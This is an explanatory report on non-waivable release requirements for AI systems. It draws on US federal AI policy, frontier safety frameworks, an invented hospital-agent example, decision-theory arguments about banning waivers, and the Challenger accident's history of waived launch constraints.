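# Release floors and non-waivable controls in AI deployment

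## What is a release floor, and what counts as a waiver?

A release floor is the set of safety requirements that an AI system must meet before launch and that nobody has the authority to waive. A waiver is a recorded decision to go ahead with a particular launch even though the system fails a requirement, made by someone senior enough to approve it and accountable for that decision. Organisations that build or deploy AI usually keep a long list of safety requirements, most of which can be waived.

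Rules are best classified by who can set them aside, because their labels are unreliable. US government agencies have "minimum" practices, "mandatory" policies and even "prohibited" uses that an official can waive, and a "block" in release software may only send the case to a human reviewer.

### How a launch decision normally works

The usual procedure comes from safety engineering. *System Safety*, an archived page of the US Department of Defense, breaks it into eight elements. A team documents its approach, lists the hazards, assesses the risk from each, chooses safeguards, applies them, and verifies that the risk has gone down. Someone then accepts the remaining risk, called the residual risk, in writing, and the team keeps managing it until the system leaves service.

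The procedure includes risk acceptance (a named person's decision to proceed with a known residual risk) because almost nothing useful is free of risk, so somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The Defense Department's interim acquisition instruction of 2013 matched the signer's rank to the size of the risk. A program manager could accept low and medium risks, a program executive officer serious ones, and a still more senior acquisition executive high ones. Larger risks were harder to get accepted, but at every level someone had the authority to accept them.

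AI developers work in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of company policies, describes one developer whose team assesses the residual risk after its evaluations and mitigations. Research and product staff review the results, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or halts it, "guided by the risk thresholds". Because the thresholds only guide the leadership team, the decision remains with that team. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise have to judge whether the risks are acceptable before they continue with development or deployment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

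US federal agencies have a more detailed version for their own use of AI. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an agency must write an impact assessment before deploying a "high-impact" system, and a reviewer who did not help develop the system must look for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person who will accept the risk, and that person signs.

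A release floor changes only the last part of this. The team still lists hazards and applies safeguards, and most of the residual risk still goes to a person to accept or reject. But each requirement in the floor is a hard gate, which means that a system that fails it cannot launch, whatever its other results. The remaining requirements are waivable controls. Passing the floor does not oblige anyone to launch, because a system can pass every hard gate and still carry more residual risk than the leadership is willing to accept.

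### Neighbouring terms

"Release floor" seems to have no standard definition, but several more widely used terms cover part of its meaning.

The term "hard block" comes from release software. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes an index for deciding whether an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions) is ready for production. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software implements the index. The index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions: behaviour in tests, quality of the context it works in, compliance evidence, and governance. It then takes the geometric mean of the four scores, so one low score reduces the result more than it would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, scores of 95, 95, 95 and 20 give about 64, compared with an ordinary average of 76.

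That still lets three good scores partly make up for a terrible one, so the index has a second stage:

final score = min(raw score, cap)

The cap on an agent's score is normally 100. If a hard block condition is present, such as a prohibited use, a tool-use breach or missing mandatory compliance evidence, the cap drops to just below the score needed for even a conditional pass. To use invented numbers, if a conditional pass requires 70 and the cap drops to 1 point below that, an agent with 90 on every dimension and one prohibited use scores 69. The index also fails closed, which means it treats missing evidence as a failed requirement.

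This cap is a hard gate written as arithmetic, but it is not a floor on its own, because it limits the score while people decide whether to launch. The same gap exists in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which describes a release check for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Each project chooses whether a failed metric blocks release, triggers a review or only appears in the report. A fixed set of critical findings, including leaked personal data, exposed secrets and prompt injection, blocks release whatever the project chose. Yet every outcome other than "promote" goes to a human consultant, and the paper calls the gate "an escalation mechanism, not an autonomous verdict". Whether the block holds therefore depends on whether the people who review it are allowed to override it.

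A survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), comes closest in structure. It separates "mandatory gates" from metrics that engineers use only for debugging. Its template sets hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, sets "minimum floors" on audit evidence, and only then looks for the most useful, fastest and cheapest system within those bounds. Usefulness never buys back a breach. (A "floor" in the survey is the lowest allowed value of one metric, whereas a release floor is the whole set of requirements.)

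A "minimum practice" is often not a release floor, because an official can waive it. Memo 25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring and a way to appeal for people harmed by a decision. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. But the agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the requirements for a specific application, after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year, and must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. These are reasonable conditions for a waivable control.

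"Red line" and "intolerable-risk threshold" are terms from the debate on catastrophic risk. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) treats them as related concepts, meant to define a measurable point at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible. Such a threshold describes the model, while a floor describes what must be true before launch. The threshold becomes part of a floor once someone attaches a rule to it, for example that no model past this point may be released without certain safeguards, and that no executive may override this requirement.

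### Floors that apply only above a threshold

Some floors apply to every launch, while conditional floors apply only to systems above a certain threshold. Most of the floors frontier developers have written are conditional and appear in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes these policies as protocols for testing models for severe risks and reducing those risks with information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices.

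The line in such a policy is usually a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Newman and colleagues recount that Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 standards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These include protection against universal jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could have released a weaker model without those protections and still complied with its policy. Google had also added an "early warning" alert, set below its critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached the alert in March 2025 but not the critical level, and Google said it had sped up its work on mitigations in response.

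The weak spot of a conditional floor is the rating, because whoever can decide that a system falls below the line can remove the requirements without waiving anything. The federal practices illustrate this, although their condition is the system's use, not its capability. They treat AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security changed the rating of several uses. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Customs and Border Protection moved a traveller identity app from "high-impact" to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no justification, and erased the risk-management entries it had already filled in. The minimum practices no longer applied to the app, though nobody had issued a waiver. The department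 did explain its downgrade of a visa database, saying that staff use it only as a search tool, which may well be correct. Because ratings have to be open to revision, it is important that the reason for a change is written down.

Memo 25-21 also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that when the deadline for the minimum practices arrived in April 2026, the Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from deployment back to pre-deployment or retired them. This exempted those uses too, but it did so by taking them out of service, as a release floor is supposed to do with a system that fails it.

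### An example: the hospital agent

Consider an invented case. A hospital wants to launch an AI agent that reads a patient's record and drafts medication orders. When a clinician confirms a draft, the order goes to the pharmacy. The hospital has written eight controls for the launch:

1. A clinician confirms every order.
2. The agent has access only to the patient assigned to it.
3. Staff can stop the agent and roll back its actions, and both functions work.
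4. A log records every action the agent takes.
5. The rate of harmful orders in testing stays under a stated limit.
6. Drafts arrive within a response-time target.
7. A manual exists in the hospital's second language.
8. The hospital has finished its quarterly bias review.

These are ordinary controls. The top four are local versions of least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight, which are among the ten principles for managing agents in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the companion report to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The limit on harmful orders resembles the caps in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, whose rule of thumb for safety-critical uses is a catastrophic rate below 0.1% on a bank of high-risk scenarios. If the hospital were federal, the minimum practices would probably apply too, since Memo 25-21 presumes AI to be high-impact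 when it affects patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment (*White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, by the law firm Winston & Strawn).

Now suppose the rollback fails its test a week before launch. The stop button halts the agent, but orders already sent to the pharmacy stay there.

### Four departures from a rule

The hospital could respond in four ways, and people tend to use the word "waiver" for all of them.

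It could grant a waiver in the strict sense by having the medical director sign a record that this agent may go live without a working rollback. The rule stays in force, and the next agent will have to meet it. NASA defines a waiver as a documented authorisation that intentionally releases a project from a requirement already under configuration control (formal control of changes), and uses "deviation" for a release granted before that point. This report counts both as waivers. NASA's procedure for safety requirements, *NPR 8715.3E*, describes asking for relief as "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". The few requirements in a release floor carry the opposite presumption, that asking for relief is neither expected nor accepted.

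Or the hospital could offer a compensating control, a substitute for the missing safeguard, such as an extra pharmacist on every shift to cancel bad orders by telephone. This may be a good idea, but the rollback still doesn't work, so the launch still needs a waiver, and the extra pharmacist is a reason to grant it. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has a similar process in its internal AI policy. Compliance is "mandatory", but an office with a compelling business reason may request a waiver if it provides a justification, the measures it already has in place, a waiver period, and milestones for reaching compliance. A hard gate can't be waived, however good the measures are.

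A finding of equivalence is a stronger claim. Suppose the engineers discover that the pharmacy's own software can recall any order as quickly and reliably as the rollback was meant to. If the hospital's rule accepts any method that achieves the recall, the system meets the requirement, and nobody has taken on extra risk. Memo 25-21 has a similar provision: an agency that cannot see a system's source code, model or data must test it another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs. The agency then complies by a method the rule itself provides, and a floor can allow that.

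A team could wrongly give this name to a waiver. If it is in a hurry, it will be tempted to present "safe enough for now", a judgement about acceptable risk, as "just as safe", a claim that evidence can refute. Teams are similarly tempted to claim that a rule does not apply. NASA's *Waiver Process*, an older set of slides, reserves the word "exception" for requirements that are irrelevant or cannot be applied, and rules out reasons such as "too hard, expensive, or time consuming".

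Finally, the hospital's safety board could amend the rule to remove rollback from the list for all later launches. Memo 25-21 was itself an amendment, replacing the previous administration's memo on the same subject. Amendments do not breach a floor, and an organisation needs them to correct early mistakes in its rules. But a board that can amend the rule the night before a launch can do most of what a waiver would allow.

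An amendment can also turn a floor into a waivable control. The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals, but now lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibitions (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". That is slightly overstated, because a waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, though Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that this condition will stop a determined official.

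### The same meeting, with and without a floor

The launch meeting at the hospital is considering two failures: the rollback does not work, and the second-language manual is unfinished.

Without a floor, both go through the same procedure. The project lead points out that the harmful-order rate was far below the limit and that a clinician confirms every order anyway. The extra pharmacist is ready to start. The group rates the residual risk as medium, and the medical director signs a 90-day waiver for the rollback, with a repair date, and a 30-day waiver for the manual. The agent goes live on Monday. No one has behaved improperly, the record is complete, and a named person is accountable.

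Now suppose the hospital has put rollback in its floor and left the manual out. The rollback did not pass its test, so the agent cannot launch on Monday. The low harmful-order rate and the pharmacist do not change that. The agent would also be blocked if the team had never run the test. The team can repair the rollback and test it again, or bring evidence of equivalence to whoever has the authority to judge it. It can also ask the board to amend the floor, but the change would apply to every later agent as well. The medical director can still waive the manual requirement, because it is outside the floor.

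If the pharmacists would have caught every bad order, as they perhaps would have, then the floor produced a false block, meaning it stopped a system that was safe to launch. The director may have judged the risk correctly but had no power to approve the launch.

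## Why should any safety requirement be impossible to waive?

A ban on waivers will sometimes stop a safe launch, as it may have done at the hospital. Anyone who defends a release floor has to show that the ban is worth having anyway.

The four arguments for making a safety requirement impossible to waive concern commitment, who bears the risk, irreversible harm, and biased risk estimates. The arguments about who bears the risk and about biased estimates show only that a developer shouldn't sign its own waivers, not that nobody should.

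### Deciding before the pressure starts

The commitment argument has four premises:

1. Before a project begins, an organisation can judge reasonably well which safeguards its systems need.
2. In the last week before launch the same people judge worse, because they have spent the money, promised a date and want to finish.
3. They can foresee this.
4. If they still have the power to waive a requirement in that week, they will use it badly.

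The people who decide whether to launch should therefore give up the power to waive certain safety requirements in advance. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) discusses the traditional version of this claim, in which a decision made calmly prevents later ones made in the heat of the moment. The philosopher Bruno Verbeek states Elster's definition of precommitment as acting now in a way that removes some of one's later options and adds none. With a release floor, the people at the launch meeting can still repair the system, postpone the launch or cancel it, but they can't launch anyway.

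In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) describes a traveller who asks for a hotel room without a television because he would rather not watch the late film and knows he will want to when it comes on. But Schelling also raises a good objection, that nobody has a neutral way to decide whether the earlier or the later self is right. In an old film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab begs the ship's blacksmith not to cauterise the stump of his leg, and the sailors hold him down. Schelling first thought this was an easy case. He later decided that he was only taking sides, and that his opinion was suspect because he wasn't about to be burned himself. People who write release rules are in the same position, because they don't feel the pressure of the launch. They also don't have all the facts about it. For example, the board that put rollback in the hospital's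 floor had never heard of the extra pharmacist.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) avoids this difficulty because its argument holds even if nobody's judgement deteriorates. It assumes policymakers who share one fixed objective and know what their actions will do. Suppose society would prefer no houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, the best policy is to build dams and levees. People know this, so they build houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees. The government makes the best choice available at each point and ends up with the outcome it was trying to avoid. Economists call this time inconsistency.

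A policymaker who acts in the second period considers everything her choice will change from then on. She ignores how people's expectation of that choice affected what they did in the first period, because those actions are already in the past. The best plan would take that effect into account. The two approaches agree only if expectations had no effect on earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour made no difference to the outcome.

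Launch waivers can work the same way. Suppose finishing the hospital's rollback on time would take $2 million from the project team's budget. If the rollback is unfinished on launch day, the hospital can postpone, which costs $10 million, or launch without it, which carries an expected loss of $6 million. The director would then be right to grant a waiver. The team can predict this months earlier, so it skips the work and saves $2 million, leaving the hospital with the expected $6 million loss. If nobody could grant a waiver, the team would finish the rollback. The hospital is therefore worse off for being able to grant waivers, even though each one is the right decision when the director signs it.

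The ban's advantage depends on the team being able to succeed. If honest work on the rollback fails with probability q, the ban costs the hospital 2 + 10q million dollars on average, compared with 6 million under discretion, so the ban is better only if q is below 40%. Commitment makes sense for requirements that a team can normally meet by trying, but not for those that depend on unsolved research.

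A self-imposed ban also may not bind anyone. Schelling points out that the law won't enforce a promise to oneself, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. A company that writes its own floor both makes and receives the promise, so it can release itself. Elster once treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, but in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to his book *Ulysses Unbound* he says he has moved towards the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Ulysses bound himself to the mast, but he also put wax in the rowers' ears. Many floors probably restrict product managers but not the board that set them. Such floors can still be useful, since product managers face much of the pressure to launch, but the board faces some of it too.

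### People who never signed

A firm that risks only its own money can reasonably decide for itself how much risk to take. When a hospital launches an agent, or a developer releases a model that could help someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. If the person who signs off counts only the firm's share of the loss, they will accept risks that those people would refuse. Newman and colleagues make the political version of this argument, saying that private companies must not be alone in deciding what is "safe enough", just as food and drug manufacturers aren't the sole judges of their own products.

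Full liability could let a firm keep its discretion over safety requirements by making it count the whole loss from a disaster, but this works only for losses the firm can pay. A $10 billion disaster would cost a firm worth $2 billion no more than a $2 billion one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the nuclear equivalent, where an accident could do more harm than any industry could compensate. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which does not reduce the danger to people living near a reactor.

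A more serious objection is that the argument does not justify a ban on waivers. It shows only that the firm should not sign them, and a regulator who answers to the public could sign instead. The objection succeeds wherever such a regulator exists, understands the technology and can see the evidence. Elsewhere, a developer that takes the argument seriously has nobody to hand the decision to, and a ban may be the best it can do on its own.

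### Harm that nobody can undo

Waivers are sensible when people can review what happened after a waiver expires and make a better decision next time, as they can after accepting a slow response time. Review comes too late if the mistake was to publish a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall the copies. A postponed launch can usually happen later, and in the meantime the team may find out whether the system is safe.

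Suppose a launch is worth $50 million, and there is a 0.4% chance that the system has a hidden flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage. Launching now has an expected value of 50 − 40 = $10 million, so a signer who compared only "launch" and "never launch" would approve. But suppose a month of testing, at a cost of $5 million, would reveal the flaw for certain. Waiting then has a much higher expected value of 0.996 × 50 − 5 = $44.8 million. If instead the firm could repair any damage after launch for $20 million, launching at once would be worth $49.9 million and testing would be a waste.

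The irreversibility of some harms doesn't by itself justify making a safety requirement impossible to waive. Delay can cause irreversible harm too, since a patient may die while waiting for the launch, from a medication error that the agent would have caught. And a signer who understood the value of waiting would refuse the waiver without a ban. Irreversibility matters mainly because the signer cannot undo a mistake, which makes any other reason to distrust her judgement more important.

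### The applicant's own estimate

Whoever decides on a waiver needs an estimate of how likely harm is without the safeguard, and that estimate normally comes from the team that wants to launch. Kierans and colleagues observe that verifying the safety of powerful AI systems falls largely to the companies themselves, or to evaluators under contract to test the final products.

A risk estimate can come out low without anyone lying. The team picks the scenarios, decides when it has tested enough and interprets ambiguous results, and it can lean slightly towards launching each time. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the better-known example.

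Teams ask for waivers when their risk estimates are low, and some of those estimates are low by mistake. So even when every team is honest, a signer who sees only the requests sees a disproportionate share of underestimates.

She would struggle to correct for this bias, say by doubling every figure, because rare events give her almost no way to measure its size. If a team claims a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the true rate is five times higher, the organisation would need hundreds of launches to notice. Teams would also find out about the doubling and might halve their figures first.

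Banning waivers doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the same team still supplies the evidence that a requirement has been met. It does make the question easier to check. An outsider can confirm in an afternoon whether the rollback recalled all the test orders, but can't check that quickly how likely serious harm is if the rollback fails. An independent estimator would help with both questions, though, so biased estimates are as much a reason to have someone else decide on waivers as to ban them.

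### A ban and discretion in numbers

A small invented model shows how these considerations combine. A launch is worth $50 million. The system lacks one required safeguard, and if it fails as a result, the failure costs $10 billion. The firm bears 10% of that cost, or $1 billion, and believes that failure is half as likely as it really is. If p is the true probability of failure, the firm will waive the requirement when

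(p ÷ 2) × $1 billion < $50 million

which means at any p below 10%. A decision-maker who knew p and counted all the harm would waive only when

p × $10 billion < $50 million

or when p is below 0.5%. The firm's limit is 20 times too high. A factor of ten comes from bearing only a tenth of the harm, and a factor of two from the underestimate.

| True probability of failure | The firm | Someone who counts all the harm | Effect of a ban |
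| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5% | Waives | Waives | Loses a good launch |
| 0.5% to 10% | Waives | Refuses | Prevents a bad launch |
| Above 10% | Refuses | Refuses | None |

A good waiver gains at most $50 million, while a bad one near the 10% limit has an expected net cost of about $950 million. But good requests may be much more common than bad ones, so the case for a ban depends on the average across all the waivers the firm would sign. Each waiver gains $50 million and has an expected cost of p × $10 billion, where p is the true probability of failure. The ban is therefore better when the average p is above 0.5%.

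Suppose a firm would approve all of 100 waiver requests, most with a failure probability of 0.1% and the rest with 4%. Each safer request brings a net gain of $40 million, and each dangerous one a net loss of $350 million. If 10 of the requests are dangerous, allowing waivers is better than banning them by $100 million. If 11 are dangerous, the ban is better by $290 million. Few firms could say confidently whether their own share of dangerous requests is low enough to justify allowing waivers.

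The result depends heavily on the firm's share of the harm. If the firm bore all of the harm but still estimated its probability at half the true value, its limit would fall from 10% to 1%. If it estimated the probability correctly but still bore a tenth of the harm, the limit would fall only to 5%. Full liability would therefore prevent most of the bad waivers without any ban, provided the firm could pay.

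The model also assumes that a ban destroys the launch's whole value. If the team can repair the safeguard in a month, at a delay cost of $5 million, a waiver saves only that amount and the break-even average falls to 0.05%. Even the requests at 0.1% would then be bad. This strongly favours banning waivers of requirements that teams can meet late.

Benefits to people outside the firm are a reason to allow waivers. Suppose the launch brings patients another $450 million. Someone who counted every benefit and every harm would then waive at any p below 5%, so the requests at 4% would become good ones. The firm now receives a tenth of the benefit and bears a tenth of the harm, so those two distortions cancel, leaving only the underestimate. The third-party argument therefore holds only if outsiders bear a larger share of the harm than they receive of the benefit. That is plausible for a model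 that might help someone make a weapon, but much less so for a hospital agent.

Finally, the model assumes that teams would make the same requests whether or not waivers were allowed. As on the flood plain, teams that expect waivers will finish fewer safeguards, so the model makes a ban on waivers look worse than it is. But a team that can't ask for a waiver may be tempted to fudge the test. A false pass is worse than an honest waiver, because the people running the system don't know that a safeguard is missing.

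### The case for discretion

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses when lawmakers should fix the content of a law in advance. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, for example "the rollback must recall every test order within a minute". With a standard, such as "the agent must be reasonably safe", whoever applies it to what happened decides afterwards what it required. Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are more likely to comply with a rule than with a standard because they can more easily find out what it requires.

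The drawback of a standard is that people may learn what it requires only after a loss, as happened in a 1932 American case that Kierans and colleagues recount. A tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was common at the time. Its owner had still breached the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one.

A rule is worth writing when many launches will raise the same question. When each launch is different, the writers put effort into a rule that will block some safe systems and miss some dangerous ones. AI launches often differ this much, since a requirement written for a chatbot may make little sense for an agent that places orders.

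Whether a requirement is a rule or a standard is partly separate from whether it can be waived. The federal minimum practices in Memo 25-21 are rules, but an official may waive them by applying a standard. A standard such as "Never launch an unreasonably dangerous system" can also be non-waivable. Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, so a rule can include exceptions from the start. The hospital's floor could accept any method that recalls orders within a minute, which would avoid many false blocks without giving anyone discretion on launch day.

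Written exceptions can't cover a hazard that nobody thought of. Suppose the hospital's agent is already in use, and engineers find a security hole that lets outsiders read patient records. They have a new version that closes the hole, but its rollback fails the test, so the floor blocks the repair. Memo 25-21 would allow a waiver here if compliance would increase the overall risk. Under a floor, the hospital would have to switch the agent off, and staff would write orders by hand. A ban on waivers assumes that not launching is safe. In this case, switching the agent off is tolerable if staff still have a working procedure for handwritten orders, but otherwise the floor makes patients less safe.

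The harm from waiting is also easy to overlook. If the hospital's agent would prevent one serious medication error a week, about 13 such errors would happen during a three-month repair. Nobody is on record as responsible for those errors, whereas a waiver names the director who took the risk.

Spinoza thought that laws could be so firm that even a king could not repeal them. In a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, Spinoza gives the Persian kings as an example, citing Daniel 6. It's an odd example. In that chapter, Daniel's enemies persuade the king to sign a decree designed to trap him. The king spends the day trying to save Daniel, but he can't change his own law and has to send him to the lions.

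### Never waive, but amend slowly

The board can still change a release floor if it may amend it through a public procedure that takes months. Kydland and Prescott end their paper with a similar proposal for economic policy. They want simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggest that Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years, which would make discretionary policy "all but impossible".

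Delay is also the main legal protection Schelling finds against rash decisions. Legislatures give a bill two readings, and some offices issue marriage licences only in the daytime. These measures work against impulses that fade before the wait is over. At the hospital, an amendment that takes effect after six months can't help a team that wants to launch on Monday. If the team can repair the rollback in three months, it has no reason to wait six for the rule to change.

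This answers much of the case for discretion, because people can correct a rule that blocks too many safe systems, though only for the future. *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (Holmes, 1988) discusses the complaint that a constitution ratified two centuries ago, and made deliberately hard to change, should not have such power over the living. A floor that the current board can amend is less open to this complaint. The delay has to suit the field, however. A two-year delay would keep a mistaken AI requirement in force through several generations of models, while rivals without a floor went ahead.

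Publicity partly addresses the problem Schelling raised, that a company can release itself from its own promise. If the company has to announce an amendment six months ahead, customers, employees and regulators can object before it takes effect. But they can't block it unless a law or contract gives them that right.

The slow procedure does not solve the problem of the security hole. Kydland and Prescott would exempt emergencies, but somebody has to decide what counts as one, and if the executives responsible for the launch decide, they will start to treat a late project as an emergency. The hospital could write a narrow exception into the floor in advance, allowing a new version to go out without a working rollback if it replaces a version already in use, closes a documented security hole, and adds no new users or abilities. In an emergency that the exception did not foresee, the hospital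 must either accept the harm or rely on an official to break the rule openly and answer for it afterwards. An organisation can tolerate that risk for a few requirements, but probably not for a hundred.

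## What do spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power show about waivers?

NASA, airlines and nuclear regulators have decided for decades when a machine may run despite failing a safety requirement. In the space shuttle program, the manager responsible for the booster rockets could waive a constraint on them himself. Aviation and nuclear power, in different ways, prevent the people who run the aircraft or the plant from waiving some requirements.

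### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and another such pair sealed the nozzle joint.

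NASA rated parts by what their failure could do. "Criticality 1" meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and "1R" meant the same for a part with a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the joint's rating through NASA's records. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint 1R, but noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. Tests since 1977 had shown the joint's metal parts bending apart under pressure, which could leave the second ring with nothing to press against. In December 1982 managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, accepted this and changed the rating to 1.

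The joint now broke a program rule that most subsystems must be "fail-safe", meaning able to complete the mission despite a failure. NASA waived the rule for the joint on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two officials told investigators that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied any connection. Glynn Lunney, a former head of the shuttle program who helped approve the waiver, testified that he had expected the second ring to work except when the parts fit together badly. The waiver did not include that assumption. Some documents at Marshall and at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

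The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it began to erode them in flight, NASA and Thiokol worked out how much erosion they could accept. In 1984 they put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing a later test, at 0.125 inches, with the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches.

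In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. Gas had cut 0.171 inches into the first ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the ring had apparently never sealed. The second ring had held, but it had eroded too. In response, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on all future flights. Under Marshall's procedures, a constraint stayed in force until someone resolved the problem or had good enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

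Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger's last launch. He argued that the first ring had been faulty from the start and the leak check had missed it. Technicians checked the seals with pressurised air, and at the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the putty in front of the rings could hide a bad seal. The check now used 200 pounds, enough to blow through the putty and expose a bad ring.

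This plausibly explained the April failure. But the test air also left holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure at the nozzle from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Mulloy agreed under questioning that the leak check could cause the erosion.

Challenger's last flight had no recorded waiver. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although Thiokol's own task force was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused to close the problem, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked it closed five days before launch, so it never came up as an open constraint in the launch review. The Rogers Commission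 found that three of the senior officials responsible for the launch, including the head of the shuttle program, had not known about the constraint or the six waivers.

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The flight record supported the engineers. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three incidents in 20 warmer flights. But the managers looked only at the flights with damage, and those showed no pattern by temperature.

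### Would a ban on waivers have prevented the accident?

A ban on waiving the 1985 constraint would have grounded the shuttle until someone solved the nozzle problem or made a convincing case that it would not recur. That might have given Thiokol time to redesign every joint. But Mulloy imposed the constraint because of the nozzle, and the joint that failed was a field joint, which had no constraint. He also seems to have treated a constraint as a demand for further review. If imposing one had meant grounding the fleet, he might not have done it.

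The fail-safe rule that NASA waived in 1983 applied to the joint that failed on Challenger. A ban on waivers would have forced a redesign three years before the accident, unless managers had kept the joint's rating at 1R, the rating for parts with a backup. They could easily have done so, because several of them still believed the backup worked. Vaughan (2004) reports in *Theorizing disaster* that more than 700 shuttle parts had the same rating as the boosters, and many of those presumably needed waivers too. NASA could not have made the fail-safe rule non-waivable without redesigning much of the shuttle, so it would probably have weakened the rule before banning waivers.

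The waivers were flawed in how they were granted and reported. Mulloy imposed the constraint, judged whether the evidence answered it, and was responsible for having the boosters ready on time. His superiors could not object because they did not know about the waivers. In *Implementation of the Recommendations*, its response to the Commission, NASA kept waivers but gave the power to establish, remove and waive constraints to the director of the whole shuttle program. Project managers could now only recommend these actions, and the pre-launch review had to cover every constraint.

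### How a defect came to look normal

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, chose Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct but later argued that it was "mistake, not misconduct". In her view, the Rogers Commission misunderstood NASA's vocabulary and took "waive" to mean "ignore", when a NASA waiver was a signed record that someone had done an extra review and a risk assessment. A launch constraint was meant to ensure that the review happened, and NASA staff did not understand it as an order to stop flying. Staff also wrote "acceptable risk" on the paperwork for parts throughout the shuttle, because NASA's procedure required engineers to decide whether each remaining risk was acceptable.

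Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the shuttle's boosters from 1977 to 1985 and found a repeating sequence. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible sign of danger. They analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle returned from its next flight, the decision became a precedent for the next one. Each step was small and had calculations behind it. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal.

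She also argues that engineers were used to trading safety against cost and schedule, so a compromise over the joint did not feel improper, and that NASA's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though the damage was widely known. Day-long arguments at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes by the top level. The Commission had found an example. After the January 1985 flight, the coldest before Challenger's last, an 18-page briefing warned that low temperature made gas more likely to pass the first ring. By the final review for the next flight, the briefing had become a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

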